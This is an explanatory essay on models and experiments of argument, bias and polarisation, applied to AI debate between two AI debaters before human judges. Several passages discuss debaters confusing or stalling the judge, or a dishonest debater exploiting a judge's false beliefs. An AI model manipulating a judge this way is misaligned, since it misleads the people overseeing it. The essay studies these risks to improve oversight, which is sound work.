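Agents who fortified often kept medium or high divergence until further disagreement was impossible, and then agreed abruptly. In most runs where agents converted each other, divergence was already very low shortly before the end. A debate can therefore increase polarisation for most of its length and remove it at the end, much as two Bayesian judges can move apart after one round of evidence and come together after three.

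Real debates are unlikely to reach maximum density, which requires enough arguments to settle every sentence under discussion and nobody ever questioning whether a conclusion follows. The final agreement also doesn't favour any particular opinion. The position that survives depends on who happens to speak and which arguments they choose, so another run from the same start could end with the opposite answer to every question.

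### What the simulation leaves out

No sentence in Kopecky's simulations is actually true or false, so divergence doesn't show how accurate the agents are. Betz's earlier simulations, which use similar agents, include a true position. Without one, Kopecky's results are evidence only about whether disagreement shrinks, which is one part of convergence on truth.

The arguments also do not differ in strength. One that rests on a single doubtful study constrains the agents as much as one that rests on fifty good studies. When Ines has to choose between giving up the tram and changing her mind about the buses, she chooses at random, whereas a careful reasoner would check the timetable. The agents are rational in the sense that they stay consistent, respond to every argument and change their views no more than they have to. Kopecky concludes that polarisation among people does not automatically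 show that anyone has reasoned badly. The simulation supports that conclusion for people who are merely consistent, but less so for people who weigh evidence, because its agents have no probabilities and no evidence to weigh.

Within a run, all agents follow the same strategy, except those that pick one at random each time. No agent attacks while another tries to convert, and none reserves its attacks for opponents. Kopecky suggests adding attacks aimed only at opponents and a preference for like-minded company, which might produce stronger effects.

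The polarisation is also modest. Few runs ended with the agents cleanly divided into two camps. Even with 20 agents and 10 sentences, where the effects were larger, every strategy produced a divergence of 0.8 or more in at most 1.5% of runs. Kopecky considers the modest effect a strength, because it leaves room for other causes of polarisation. He also warns against applying the results directly to human behaviour.

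### From a group to a judge

In the simulation, every agent speaks, listens and changes its opinions, whereas in an AI debate the two debaters keep the answers they began with and only the judge has to respond. Catching an opponent in a contradiction helps a debater only if it affects the judge, so debaters aim their arguments at the judge even when they address each other. A debater may also have to defend an answer it would otherwise reject, in which case "premises the speaker accepts" means premises the debater is prepared to assert.

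A single judge cannot polarise, so the counterpart of divergence is the spread of opinion across several judges. The gap between judge groups measures only the part of that spread that concerns the answer to the question. If two groups agreed on the answer but disagreed about most of the premises, the gap would be zero while their divergence remained high.

With the judge as the target, the strategies work as follows, provided that the judge obeys the rules of the simulation.

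| Strategy | What the debater does | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Argues from its own premises to a conclusion the judge rejects | None, unless the judge happens to share the premises |
| Fortify | Argues from its own premises to its own answer | None on a judge who rejects the premises; strengthens the position of one who accepts them and the answer |
| Convert | Argues from the judge's premises to its own answer | A judge who rejects the answer must change something |
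| Undercut | Argues from the judge's premises to a conclusion the judge rejects | The judge must change something |

A reward for winning the judge's verdict should therefore favour convert and undercut arguments. If the judge believes the buses are poor, a debater who opposes the tram does better to start from that belief than to insist the buses are good. The debater should also choose premises the judge would be reluctant to give up. In the simulation, agents give up all opinions equally easily, so two times out of three Tom responds to the undercut by changing his mind about the buses. Real judges hold some opinions more firmly than others, and if they won't give up the premise, they can only accept the conclusion.

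Fortifying can also help when the judge already agrees. Suppose the judge shares Maria's position on all three sentences. Before she argues, an opponent could get the judge to support the tram by changing just one of the judge's opinions. Her argument rules out the combination of frequent buses, cheap buses and a tram, so the opponent now has to change two. The judge also accepts her premises, so the argument counts as convert as well as fortify. For a debater who wants to win, only the judge's opinion of the premises matters.

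The reward gives debaters a reason to use the judge's premises, but that is only part of why the convert and undercut strategies brought opposed groups together. In the simulation, the whole group also hears each argument, which constrains every member from then on. If each judge has a separate debate, nothing said to one constrains the other. A debater for the tram can tell Tom that poor buses make it necessary, and a debater against it can tell Maria that good buses make it unnecessary. Both debaters win by arguing from their judge's own premises, and the two judges disagree as much as before.

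Showing the same debate to both judges would remove this difficulty, but then the debaters have to decide whom to address. If they are rewarded for winning a majority of verdicts, a debater who already has most of the judges has little reason to address the rest. To encourage the exchanges that reduced divergence in the simulation, the reward would have to depend on winning over judges who began on the other side. Verified quotations may also help because, like the new sentences in the later version of the simulation, they can give opposed judges premises on which they have not yet taken sides.

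The debaters would also need to know what the judges believe. Kopecky's speakers can inspect the target's entire position before they choose an argument. A debater usually has to infer the judge's beliefs from a few questions or a stated probability. If it guesses wrongly, an intended convert argument becomes an attack or a fortify argument, which moves only judges who happen to share its premises. If most of those judges already lean towards the debater's answer, the debate can drive the judges further apart.

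Even a debater who guesses correctly needs judges to accept that the conclusion follows from the premises. Every agent in the simulation does so, whatever the conclusion is. A judge with biased processing may grant the premises but deny that the conclusion follows, or start to doubt a premise only after seeing where it leads. The model has no such judges, so its results for convert and undercut may not hold for them.

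The figures are also hard to apply to AI debates because the differences between strategies in the results table appear after roughly 90 to 130 arguments. If an AI debate had ten arguments with two premises each, and each argument ruled out an eighth of the remaining positions, density would reach only about 0.10, and the judges would still be almost as free to disagree as they were at the start.

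Even if all these conditions held, the judges might converge on the wrong answer. A debater defending a falsehood can use any false belief that the judge holds. In Carro and colleagues' example, the judge believes that supersonic aircraft never existed, which is the premise the dishonest debater needs. The honest debater would have to establish first that such aircraft existed, or find another of the judge's beliefs that leads to the truth. If the judge has no such belief, arguing from the judge's premises helps only the dishonest debater.

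## Simulations that score truth as well as agreement

In *Debate Dynamics*, Betz (2013) used agents much like Kopecky's to study whether controversy leads opponents to agree, in one part of the book, and whether it brings them closer to the truth, in the other. Betz starts with random arguments, then tests the four strategies that Kopecky later adopted, and then adds debates with many participants. His debaters take strict turns and argue at random whenever their strategy gives them nothing to say. They stop at a fixed inferential density, which measures how far arguments have narrowed the range of coherent positions. Kopecky took his stopping point of 0.8 from Betz.

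A modeller can add truth to such a model by picking one complete position and declaring it correct. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) pick one at random in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, which uses a two-person model based on Betz's. The debaters do not know which position is true, but in the basic version they can use only arguments that do not rule it out. Their premises may be false, but they cannot argue from true premises to a false conclusion. A debater's accuracy is the share of sentences on which their position matches the true one, and agreement is the share on which the two debaters' positions match each other. If the arguments eliminate every position but one, the remaining position must be the true one, whereas in Kopecky's simulations it could be any position.

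Before that point, agreement is a poor guide. With three sentences, each argument with two premises rules out exactly one of the eight positions. Suppose the arguments come up at random, and each debater is equally likely to hold any position that is left, whatever the other holds. Simple arithmetic then gives these figures:

| Positions left | Density | Average accuracy | Average agreement | Chance that two debaters who agree on everything are right |
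|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 57% | 57% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 71% | 71% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy and agreement rise together on average, mostly at the end. But when only two positions are left, two debaters who fully agree are as likely to share the false position as the true one. Each already had a 50% chance of being right, so an observer who sees them agree learns nothing more about whether they are right.

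Accuracy can rise sooner in a larger debate. An argument about three sentences cannot rule out a position that is right about all three. In a debate over 20 sentences, a position that is right about 18 has a 72% chance of being right about three chosen at random, while one that is right about 10 has an 11% chance. Random arguments therefore tend to eliminate the positions furthest from the truth first. At a density of 0.8, though, 16 positions are still open, and debaters can agree on a false one.

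Handfield and colleagues compare 16 strategies, each with a rule for choosing premises and a rule for choosing conclusions. In the basic version, accuracy is usually highest when at least one debater is *bold*. A bold debater argues from premises that one debater accepts to a conclusion that the same debater rejects, so that debater has to change position. When used against the opponent, this resembles undercutting, but the speaker need not accept the conclusion. Fortifying is one of the *conservative* strategies, which never force a change on one of the two debaters. When both debaters use conservative strategies, they learn much less. Strategies that draw on both debaters' beliefs, like converting, range from good to poor.

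### Wanting the truth but not wanting to change one's mind

The bold strategies that find truth fastest also make people change their minds most often. Handfield and colleagues give each debater the payoff

u = w·v − d

where v is the number of true beliefs the debater has at the end, and d is the number of times they changed their mind about a sentence on the way. The weight w is the number of changes they would put up with to gain one true belief.

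Handfield and colleagues work through a short debate that the sentences about buses and trams can illustrate. Suppose it is true that the buses are frequent, that they are cheap and that the city should build a tram. Ines believes all three. Omar agrees except that he thinks the buses are infrequent. His strategy is to argue from premises he accepts to a conclusion Ines rejects, and the only admissible argument of this kind is "the buses are infrequent and cheap, so the city should not build a tram". This refutes Omar's own position, because he wants the tram. Either he accepts that the buses are frequent, which makes him right about everything, or he gives up the tram and is right only about the price. He cannot decide that the buses are expensive, because an earlier argument has ruled out combining infrequent, expensive buses with a tram.

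If w is 4.5, Omar's two true beliefs were worth 9 before he spoke. Afterwards he has either 3 × 4.5 − 1 = 12.5 or 1 × 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, an average of 8. If the debate ended there, he would have done better on average to keep quiet. If it continued until only the truth was left, he would end up with three true beliefs even after the unlucky choice. By the shortest route, he would have changed his mind three times, for a payoff of 10.5. The debater who has to move bears the losses from a refutation immediately, but both debaters benefit later because there is one fewer false position they could move to.

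Each debater would therefore like the other to do the work. Handfield and colleagues look for *equilibria*, pairs of strategies in which neither debater could gain by switching alone. In their main examples, each turn has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Debates last four turns on average, and only about one in five lasts the seven turns needed to eliminate every false position.

With a weight of 2.5, some of the debaters' choices form a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each debater does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both cooperated. Here, the uncooperative choice is to fortify, and the cooperative one is to argue from a premise the speaker rejects to a conclusion the opponent rejects. When all the strategies are available, at least one debater refuses to debate in equilibrium, so both keep their random opinions and are right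 half the time. With a weight of 3.5, one debater repeatedly refutes their own position, while the other argues from their own premises to conclusions the first already accepts. The second debater benefits from the first one's efforts and contributes less, and a different pair of strategies would have a higher average payoff.

At 4.5, the same lopsided arrangement is an equilibrium and now also gives the pair their highest average payoff, but they would find more truth if both were bold. At 9.5 both are bold, and payoff and truth no longer conflict. Mutual refusal is still an equilibrium, because if one person refuses to debate, the other can't start a debate alone.

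Caring more about truth does not always make debaters more accurate. For some weights on truth and agreement, no pair of fixed strategies is stable, so each debater must choose at random, in proportions that leave the other indifferent between strategies. If one debater comes to value truth more, the strategies that help them find it become more attractive to them. The opponent must then frustrate those strategies more often to make the debater indifferent again, and accuracy falls. This happens even when Handfield and colleagues select the most accurate equilibrium.

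The simulations also let debaters mistakenly accept arguments that rule out the truth. A bold debater who has reached the true position can continue only by refuting it. With an error rate of 10%, the chance of this happening is 10% on each further turn and 65% over ten turns. Less argumentative strategies do better in long debates of this kind because they can reach a stalemate before anyone rules out the truth. At high error rates, debaters mostly prefer not to debate.

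### How close this is to a reward for winning

AI debate is zero-sum, but the debaters in Handfield and colleagues' model have no judge and gain nothing from each other's mistakes. Their payoffs are positively correlated throughout the range studied, so they always have some room to cooperate. The model still resembles AI debate in one respect. Its debaters dislike changing their minds, and an advocate with an assigned answer also has something to lose from an argument that might refute it, however much everyone else would learn.

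The two incentives can also lead to similar behaviour. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses simple debates in which debaters compete to persuade a judge, and finds incentives to confuse the judge or stall to avoid losing. Stalling resembles a refusal to debate in Handfield's model. But debaters in that model gain nothing by deliberately confusing each other, since a debater's payoff does not depend on what the other believes.

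Handfield's payoff better describes judges who deliberate among themselves. They may sincerely want the right answer and still prefer that someone else reconsider. Rewarding AI debaters for honesty would not remove that problem.

### Bias in producing arguments and bias in judging them

*Myside bias* is people's tendency to favour their own side when they reason. Some psychologists restrict the term to producing arguments, where people readily find faults in a rival view and overlook those in their own. Others also include evaluating arguments, which is where biased processing occurs. The two forms seem to affect polarisation differently.

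Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Based Model of MySide Bias in Scientific Debates*, simulate bias only in how scientists produce arguments. Ten scientists choose between two research programmes, such as continental drift and the older view that continents do not move. Each programme rests on five central arguments and has a hidden strength between 0 and 1. The correct choice is the stronger programme.

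At each step, every scientist picks an argument at random and tries to refute it. The chance of success is 1 minus the argument's strength, so the better programme is harder to attack. Others can then refute the refutation. Each scientist learns of only some of the new arguments, counts how many of each programme's central arguments still stand, and supports the programme with more. Even in biased communities, this count is impartial, and bias affects only the search for refutations. With a bias of 0.3, a scientist facing an argument of strength 0.5 has a 20% chance of refuting it if it helps their own side and an 80% chance if it helps the other.

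Without bias, the stronger programme wins a majority on average, regardless of how the scientists were divided at the start. If it is stronger by 0.2, the curve that Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues fitted to their results gives it between eight and nine of the ten scientists after 100 steps. With a bias of 0.3, the starting division matters a great deal. If nine of the ten scientists start out supporting the weaker programme, it keeps its majority, because nine people are looking for faults in the stronger programme and only one is looking for faults in the weaker one. The fitted curve for biased communities gives the weaker programme about nine supporters at the end.

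When five scientists start on each side, a biased community ends up with about the same average support as an unbiased one. For the smallest case, with one agent on each side and one central argument per programme, Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues prove that bias leaves the expected support unchanged after one step. This is encouraging for AI debate, which also puts one advocate on each side. A community-wide filter against weak arguments helped less than an even split, and it barely helped when the two programmes were similar in strength.

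Biased communities were also less polarised. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues measure polarisation by dividing the size of the smaller camp by the size of the larger, so a split of five to five scores 1, nine to one scores 0.11 and unanimity scores 0. Biased and unbiased communities were about equally likely to become unanimous, but the agreement lasted longer in biased communities, where hardly anyone finds objections to a view that everybody shares. In an unbiased community, somebody may still find a serious objection and change a few minds. At the end of the runs, more of the biased communities were therefore still unanimous, sometimes in support of the weaker programme.

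This result depends partly on the measure, which counts how many agents are in each camp but not how far apart the camps are. Kopecky's group divergence would also capture that distance. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues note that in most models of bias in evaluation, polarisation increases or lasts longer. That warning seems more relevant to AI debate, where a judge reads arguments that others have produced.

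Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd*, model bias in how agents evaluate arguments. The agents update their beliefs by a version of Bayes' rule that gives too much weight to arguments for what they already believe and too little to arguments against it. The bias grows with the strength of the prior belief, and undecided agents have none. It can help or harm a group, depending on how it is distributed between those who are right and those who are wrong.

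Small groups in this model are more likely to reach the right answer than large ones. Without discussion, large groups do better if voters err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. Discussion makes people's errors depend on each other, so extra members are no longer independent checks. According to Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues, the biased agents in Baccini's model did better than unbiased ones mostly in small groups that already leaned towards the truth. If this carried over to AI debate, adding more judges might not correct for bias when the judges discuss the case before voting.

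### Whether low polarisation is evidence of truth

In the simulations of biased scientists, the groups that start out most divided do best, so polarisation is not a reliable sign of error. An even split, which is the most polarised starting point, neutralises the bias. A nine-to-one split looks close to consensus but is much more likely to preserve a mistake.

Voting produces a similar surprise. In work with Betz, Kopecky had agents who each held a consistent position vote on every sentence separately. The majority's answers can contradict each other even though no voter does. Suppose three judges all accept that if the buses are frequent and cheap, the city should not build a tram:

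| | Buses frequent | Buses cheap | Build a tram |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second judge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third judge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority's position breaks the rule that all three judges accept. If that rule is correct, at least one of the majority's answers must be false. Kopecky found that such contradictions became much more likely as the diversity of opinion in a group increased, but not as polarisation increased. The extreme case shows why. If a group consists of two unanimous camps of unequal size, the majority's answers are the larger camp's position, which is consistent but may still be false.

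In some situations, a group can agree only if some of its members are mistaken. Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025), in *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, simulate two subgroups with opposed interests who discuss three options. Each subgroup has a different best option, and the third is everyone's second best. With full information the subgroups would disagree, so they can reach consensus only while some members misjudge what is good for them. *Advocates* argue for whatever they currently think is best for themselves. *Diplomats* do the same, but switch to their second choice when their first is the one the listener likes least. Diplomats reached consensus more often when members started with accurate views of their own interests. When those views were inaccurate, advocates tended to converge while diplomats ended in disagreement. Judges may face this problem when a debate is about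 what a city should build, rather than about a factual question with one right answer.

Low polarisation is therefore weak evidence of truth-finding unless we also know how the group reached it. Suppose again that one research programme is stronger by 0.2 and the scientists have a bias of 0.3. They end up mostly supporting the stronger programme if they start evenly divided, but mostly supporting the weaker one if they start nine to one in its favour. The majority is almost the same size in both cases. Ten judges who agree after a debate give better evidence for their answer if five of them began on each side.

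## People who are given both sides

In Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues' simulation, scientists were biased in how they searched for faults but counted the surviving arguments impartially. Human readers are less impartial. In Lord, Ross and Lepper's 1979 experiment, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence, and both camps said it had strengthened their views. If balanced information generally had this effect, a debate protocol would drive judges apart. Later experiments with proper comparison groups suggest that it does not.

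### The death-penalty experiment

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment, and their online appendix describes the original procedure. Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class and selected 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, 24 on each side. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters varied which method went with which result.

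For each study, students first read a card with the result and rated how far their views had moved, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read the details of the method and some criticisms of it. After that, they rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote a short explanation, and rated their change of view again.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 1979: quality rating of the pro-deterrence study minus the other | +3.1 | −1.8 |
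| 1979: self-rated change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| Replication: quality rating of the pro-deterrence study minus the other | +3.2 | −2.8 |
| Replication: self-rated change in support for the death penalty | +2.6 | −3.1 |

The replication used 118 people recruited online and had the same result. Each camp preferred the study that agreed with it, which psychologists call *biased assimilation*. Each camp also reported moving further from the other.

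In the original experiment, the result cards alone moved both camps in the same direction. The pro-deterrence card made supporters 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points more favourable to the death penalty, and the anti-deterrence card made them 0.7 and 0.9 points less favourable. But after reading the details and criticisms, supporters reported that a study against deterrence had made them 0.7 points more favourable. If the criticisms caused this, it would be worrying for AI debate, which consists largely of criticism. In the replication, however, the camps reported moving apart after the result cards alone, so the criticisms may not be the cause.

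There are two objections to the conclusion that mixed evidence polarises people. The first is that Lord and colleagues asked students how far they had moved, instead of asking for their opinions before and after. Someone who feels vindicated may report a large shift and still give the same answer as before. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarisation in reported changes of attitude towards capital punishment, but according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared measured opinions has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation occurs after people read mixed evidence, but infrequently. They distinguished it from a neutral person taking a side after reading the evidence.

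Guess and Coppock put more weight on the other objection, that the experiment had no control group. Every student read the same mixed evidence, so nobody knows how students would have answered after reading something else or thinking about the death penalty for as long without reading anything.

### Opposed groups that move in the same direction

Guess and Coppock therefore ran three experiments in which they randomly assigned people to see different amounts of evidence on each side. The gun control experiment used a nationally representative American sample, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando. For the other two, they recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participant counts and the shifts in support for the death penalty below include the corrections in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*.

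| Experiment | Comparison | Change among opponents | Change among supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter gun laws, 2,122 people | A graph of evidence against, compared with no evidence | 3 points less support | 7 points less support |
| Higher minimum wage, 1,169 people | Two videos in favour, compared with one on each side | Preferred wage up $0.60 | Up $1.40 |
| | Two videos against, compared with one on each side | Down $0.70 | Down $1.70 |
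| Death penalty, 686 people | Two studies in favour, compared with two against | Support up 0.2 on a 7-point scale | Up 0.7 |
| | | Belief in deterrence up 1.0 | Up 1.0 |

Of the 24 main estimates in the three experiments, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of the 24 were statistically significant. But on a broader index of opinions about gun policy, the evidence had almost no effect on either camp. Guess and Coppock also acknowledge that an average can hide a few people who moved against the evidence.

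Most of these comparisons involve one-sided evidence, whereas a debate judge hears both sides. The same experiments also gave some people evidence from both sides. People who watched one minimum-wage video on each side wanted a higher wage than people who watched videos on an unrelated aspect of the law. The difference was $0.60 among opponents and $0.49 among supporters. In the death-penalty experiment, one study on each side raised belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points in both camps, compared with two inconclusive studies, though the estimate for supporters was not statistically significant. Balanced evidence moved both camps in the same direction, presumably because one side's material was a little more persuasive.

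However, opinions on the right minimum wage were more spread out after a balanced pair of videos with two older presenters than after the unrelated videos, with a standard deviation of $4.28 against $2.77. This could happen if some people responded more strongly than others, without anybody moving the wrong way. The other balanced pairs produced smaller spreads, from $2.94 to $3.32.

People in the death-penalty experiment rated the study that agreed with their views much more highly. Despite this biased assimilation, their beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence they happened to receive. A person can think a study is poor and still learn something from it. In debate experiments, then, a judge's low opinion of a debater's arguments is weak evidence that the arguments had no effect.

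*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) extends the case to 23 randomised experiments on subjects such as immigration, free trade and drone strikes. Coppock argues that opposed groups respond to information in the same direction and by about the same small amount. He distinguishes persuasive information from signals about which group holds a view. Guess and Coppock also note that telling people which party supports a policy can move partisans in opposite directions. A debater who mentions that a party backs a claim may therefore divide judges whom the evidence alone would have moved in the same direction.

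When both groups shift their views in the same direction by the same amount, they become more accurate if the evidence favours the truth, but the gap between them stays the same, as happened in the COVID-19 debates.

### When opposite movement obeys Bayes' rule

Even if the views of the students in 1979 really had moved apart, the students might not have been reasoning badly. Like Jern and colleagues' chess spectators, they may have differed in a background belief, such as whether academic research has a political slant.

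Suppose research is slanted against the death penalty and, to use invented numbers, a study denying deterrence appears 90% of the time whether or not executions deter murder. A study finding deterrence has to overcome the slant, so it appears 40% of the time if executions deter murder and 10% of the time if they don't. The probability of seeing both studies is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if executions deter murder and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if they don't, so the mixed evidence favours deterrence by 4 to 1. If research is slanted the other way, the same reasoning favours the opposite conclusion by 4 to 1.

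A supporter who thinks there is a 70% chance of a slant against the death penalty, and a 30% chance of a slant in favour, has to average the two cases:

likelihood ratio = (0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.09) / (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.36) = 0.279 / 0.171 ≈ 1.63

If the supporter's belief in deterrence started at 0.70, it rises to 0.79. An opponent with the opposite suspicion falls from 0.30 to 0.21. They agree about how a slant works, but each thinks the unwelcome study would have appeared anyway and the welcome one is informative.

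Trust in a particular research method would not produce the same pattern. Someone who trusts before-and-after comparisons should become more favourable to deterrence when that method supports it and less favourable when it doesn't. Lord and colleagues varied which method supported which conclusion, so these shifts should roughly cancel out across the students. A rational explanation of their result needs a background belief about studies that reach a particular conclusion, such as a suspicion that they are slanted.

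Debaters can sometimes address such a belief directly. If they convinced both readers that the two slants were equally likely, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and neither reader would change their opinion. If they argued only about the two studies, the cause of the disagreement would remain.

### Groups that exchange arguments

Reading both sides once may change opinions very little, but small tendencies can accumulate as people talk to each other. Mäs and Flache (2013) showed this in a model that *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022) describes. There are 30 arguments for a proposal and 30 against, and each agent remembers ten. The agent's opinion depends on how many of those ten are on each side. When two agents meet, one passes an argument to the other, who puts it first in memory and forgets the argument that has gone unused the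 longest.

Agents in this model accept welcome and unwelcome arguments equally readily, but they prefer to talk to agents with similar opinions, a tendency sociologists call *homophily*. An agent who remembers seven arguments for the proposal and three against will mostly meet other supporters, whose new arguments in favour push out the remaining arguments against. The same happens among opponents, and if homophily is strong enough, the group separates into two extreme camps. In a simpler version with three arguments on each side and no homophily, all the agents ended up with the same arguments and therefore the same opinion.

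In *Rational social and political polarization* (Singer, Bramson and colleagues, 2019), groups of agents polarise because their memory is limited. The agents share reasons from a pool of 500 but can each remember only seven. When an agent's memory is full, it drops a reason that conflicts with the view its other reasons support. Groups don't polarise if their agents can remember everything. Kopecky's agents, by contrast, polarised even with perfect memory, no preference for like-minded company and no bias against unwelcome arguments.

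Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, drop homophily and add biased processing. Each agent in their model accepts or rejects four arguments for a proposal and four against. Its opinion, o, is the number of accepted arguments in favour minus the number against, so it ranges from −4 to 4. When an agent hears a new argument, the chance that it accepts the argument is

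p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βov))

where v is 1 for an argument in favour and −1 for an argument against. The parameter β measures the strength of the bias. If β is zero, the agent accepts any argument half the time. If β is 0.5, an agent with an opinion of 2 accepts an argument in favour 73% of the time and an argument against 27% of the time. For an agent at 4, the figures are 88% and 12%. Undecided agents show no bias, whatever the value of β.

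At each step, the program pairs agents at random and one of each pair passes on an argument. The outcome depends on β:

- With no bias, the group settles on a moderate opinion.
- With a weak bias, it quickly reaches agreement at one extreme. A small majority on one side produces more arguments for that side, and agents who lean that way accept them more readily. Either extreme is equally likely when the starting opinions are balanced, and the model has no true answer, so this agreement is no evidence that bias helps a group to find the truth.
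- Above a β of about 1, the group can split into two opposed camps. The split eventually collapses into agreement at one extreme, but the time this takes grows exponentially with β.

In simulations of the full model, Banisch and Wessels (2024) find the transition to a split at a bias between 1 and 1.25, after conversion to the same scale (*Mean-field analysis for cognitively-grounded opinion dynamics with confirmation bias*). In a simplified version they derive, which treats the population as two uniform blocks, a split is stable from about 0.65. Homophily lowers the bias needed for a split.

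### Estimating the bias in real readers

To measure how biased people are, Banisch and Shamon used data from a survey experiment that Shamon and colleagues had run in Germany in 2017. The 1,078 participants came from a volunteer panel that does not represent the population. Each gave their opinion of six ways of generating electricity on a nine-point scale. They then read seven arguments for and seven against one of the six, rated how persuasive each argument was, and gave their opinion again. Supporters of a technology generally found the arguments for it more persuasive, while opponents found the arguments against it more persuasive. The difference grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the initial opinion, as the formula assumes.

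The model predicts how much a balanced set of arguments will change an opinion. With four possible arguments on each side, the average change is

expected change = 2 tanh(βo/2) − o/2

The second term pulls opinions towards the middle. Someone who already supports a technology has accepted most of the arguments for it, so more of the arguments against it are new. The first term, in which tanh is a standard S-shaped function, is the effect of the bias and pushes opinions outwards. The formula gives these average changes for people who begin on the supporting side:

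| Bias β | Starting at 1 | Starting at 2 | Starting at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| 0.4 | −0.11 | −0.24 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.08 | −0.48 |
| 0.8 | +0.26 | +0.33 | −0.16 |

Negative numbers mean the person becomes more moderate. When β is above 0.5, people with mild opinions become more extreme after reading both sides, although people at the end of the scale may still move back slightly.

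Banisch and Shamon chose the β that best matched how the participants' opinions changed. Their estimate was about 0.5 overall, which fitted the data significantly better than no bias. For individual technologies, it ranged from about 0.25 to 0.7. The estimates for gas and biomass were below the tipping point, while those for coal, solar power and both kinds of wind power were above it. The model therefore predicts that balanced arguments moderate opinions on gas and biomass and make opinions on the others somewhat more extreme.

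All six estimates are below 1, so bias alone should not split a group that discusses any of these technologies into lasting camps. The group is more likely to end up agreeing at one extreme. But the estimates are rough. Participants gave their second opinion right after reading, so the experiment cannot show whether the changes lasted. Some of the apparent moderation may also come from people answering the same question slightly differently the second time, in which case the true bias would be stronger.

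A bias near the tipping point fits rather well with Coppock's claim that opposed groups move in parallel. Suppose β is 0.5 and people hear only the four arguments in favour. A supporter at 2 has, on average, one left to accept and accepts it 73% of the time, for a gain of 0.73. An opponent at −2 has three left and accepts each 27% of the time, for a gain of 0.81. The opponent is much more resistant to each argument but has more of them left to accept, so both move by nearly the same amount. Nobody in this model moves away from the argument they have just heard. Bias above the tipping point can still drive people apart, because supporters then gain more from the favourable half of a balanced set than they lose from the other half, and the reverse happens to opponents.

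Banisch and Shamon later added to the model an outside source that supplies equal numbers of arguments for and against, much as a debate does. In simulations with 500 agents, this source could make it easier for opinions to split. When agents got more than about 70% of their arguments from it, opinions were closer to two camps than to any other pattern once β reached about 0.7, the top of the range estimated for the German participants. This is likely because the steady supply keeps the smaller camp from running out of arguments. With this addition, the model could also reproduce the survey's distribution of opinions, though Banisch and Shamon acknowledge that other models might fit equally well.

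### One judge reading one debate

Like the people in these experiments, a judge in an AI debate has a prior belief, reads arguments on both sides and probably favors the ones that support that belief. But a judge who reads one transcript does not choose like-minded people to talk to or exchange arguments with a group. Forgetting is also less of a problem, because the judge can reread what each debater wrote.

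Repeated exchange matters most. Suppose two judges start at 2 and −2 with a β of 0.7, the highest of the German estimates. According to the formula, one balanced debate moves each of them outwards by about 0.2, so the distance between them grows from 4 to 4.4, out of a possible 8. Neither judge changes sides, so the verdicts stay the same. If the formula applied anew to each debate in a long series of balanced debates on the same issue, the judges would end up at about 3.3 and −3.3. The value of β at which a group splits is therefore the wrong test for a single debate, but it becomes relevant if judges deliberate afterwards, or if people regularly read AI debates on an issue and pass the arguments on.

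These experiments also kept the arguments balanced. Lord and colleagues invented two studies of similar quality, and the German participants read equal numbers of arguments for each side. In a debate, an honest debater tries to upset that balance by showing that the opponent's arguments fail. If only the arguments for the true answer survived, and β were 0.5, a judge who started at −2 would move towards the truth by 0.81 and one who started at 2 by 0.73. If β were 0.7, they would move towards it by 0.59 and 0.80, and so end up further apart. These calculations assume that a biased judge can tell when a debater has refuted an argument, which none of these experiments tested.

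## AI debates on COVID-19 and climate before opposed judges

Participants in the death penalty and energy experiments read material that researchers had fixed in advance, whereas in a debate an opponent can answer an argument as soon as it is made. Rahman and colleagues had two copies of the language model GPT-4o debate in front of people with opposed views of the pandemic, and recorded each person's verdict before and after.

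### Judges, claims and debaters

Rahman and colleagues used the paid-research website Prolific to recruit English speakers in the United States who had told the site they were for or against COVID-19 vaccines. From 39,736 eligible people, they collected 650 survey responses, paying about $16 an hour. The survey covered the origin of the virus, the safety and effectiveness of vaccines, and whether masks protect people. The researchers defined sceptics as people who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. After removing people whose answers were unclear or inconsistent, the researchers kept 34 mainstream judges and 34 sceptical ones.

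Each judge assessed up to 15 factual claims, such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness." The researchers gave a language model six criteria for choosing the claims. A claim had to be realistic and checkable, its wording could not give away the answer, and the wrong answer had to seem plausible to a non-expert. Its truth could not depend on the date, and people's existing beliefs had to be something that might affect their first verdict. GPT-4o then matched claims to the survey questions that each judge had answered. The researchers balanced true and false claims across the judges.

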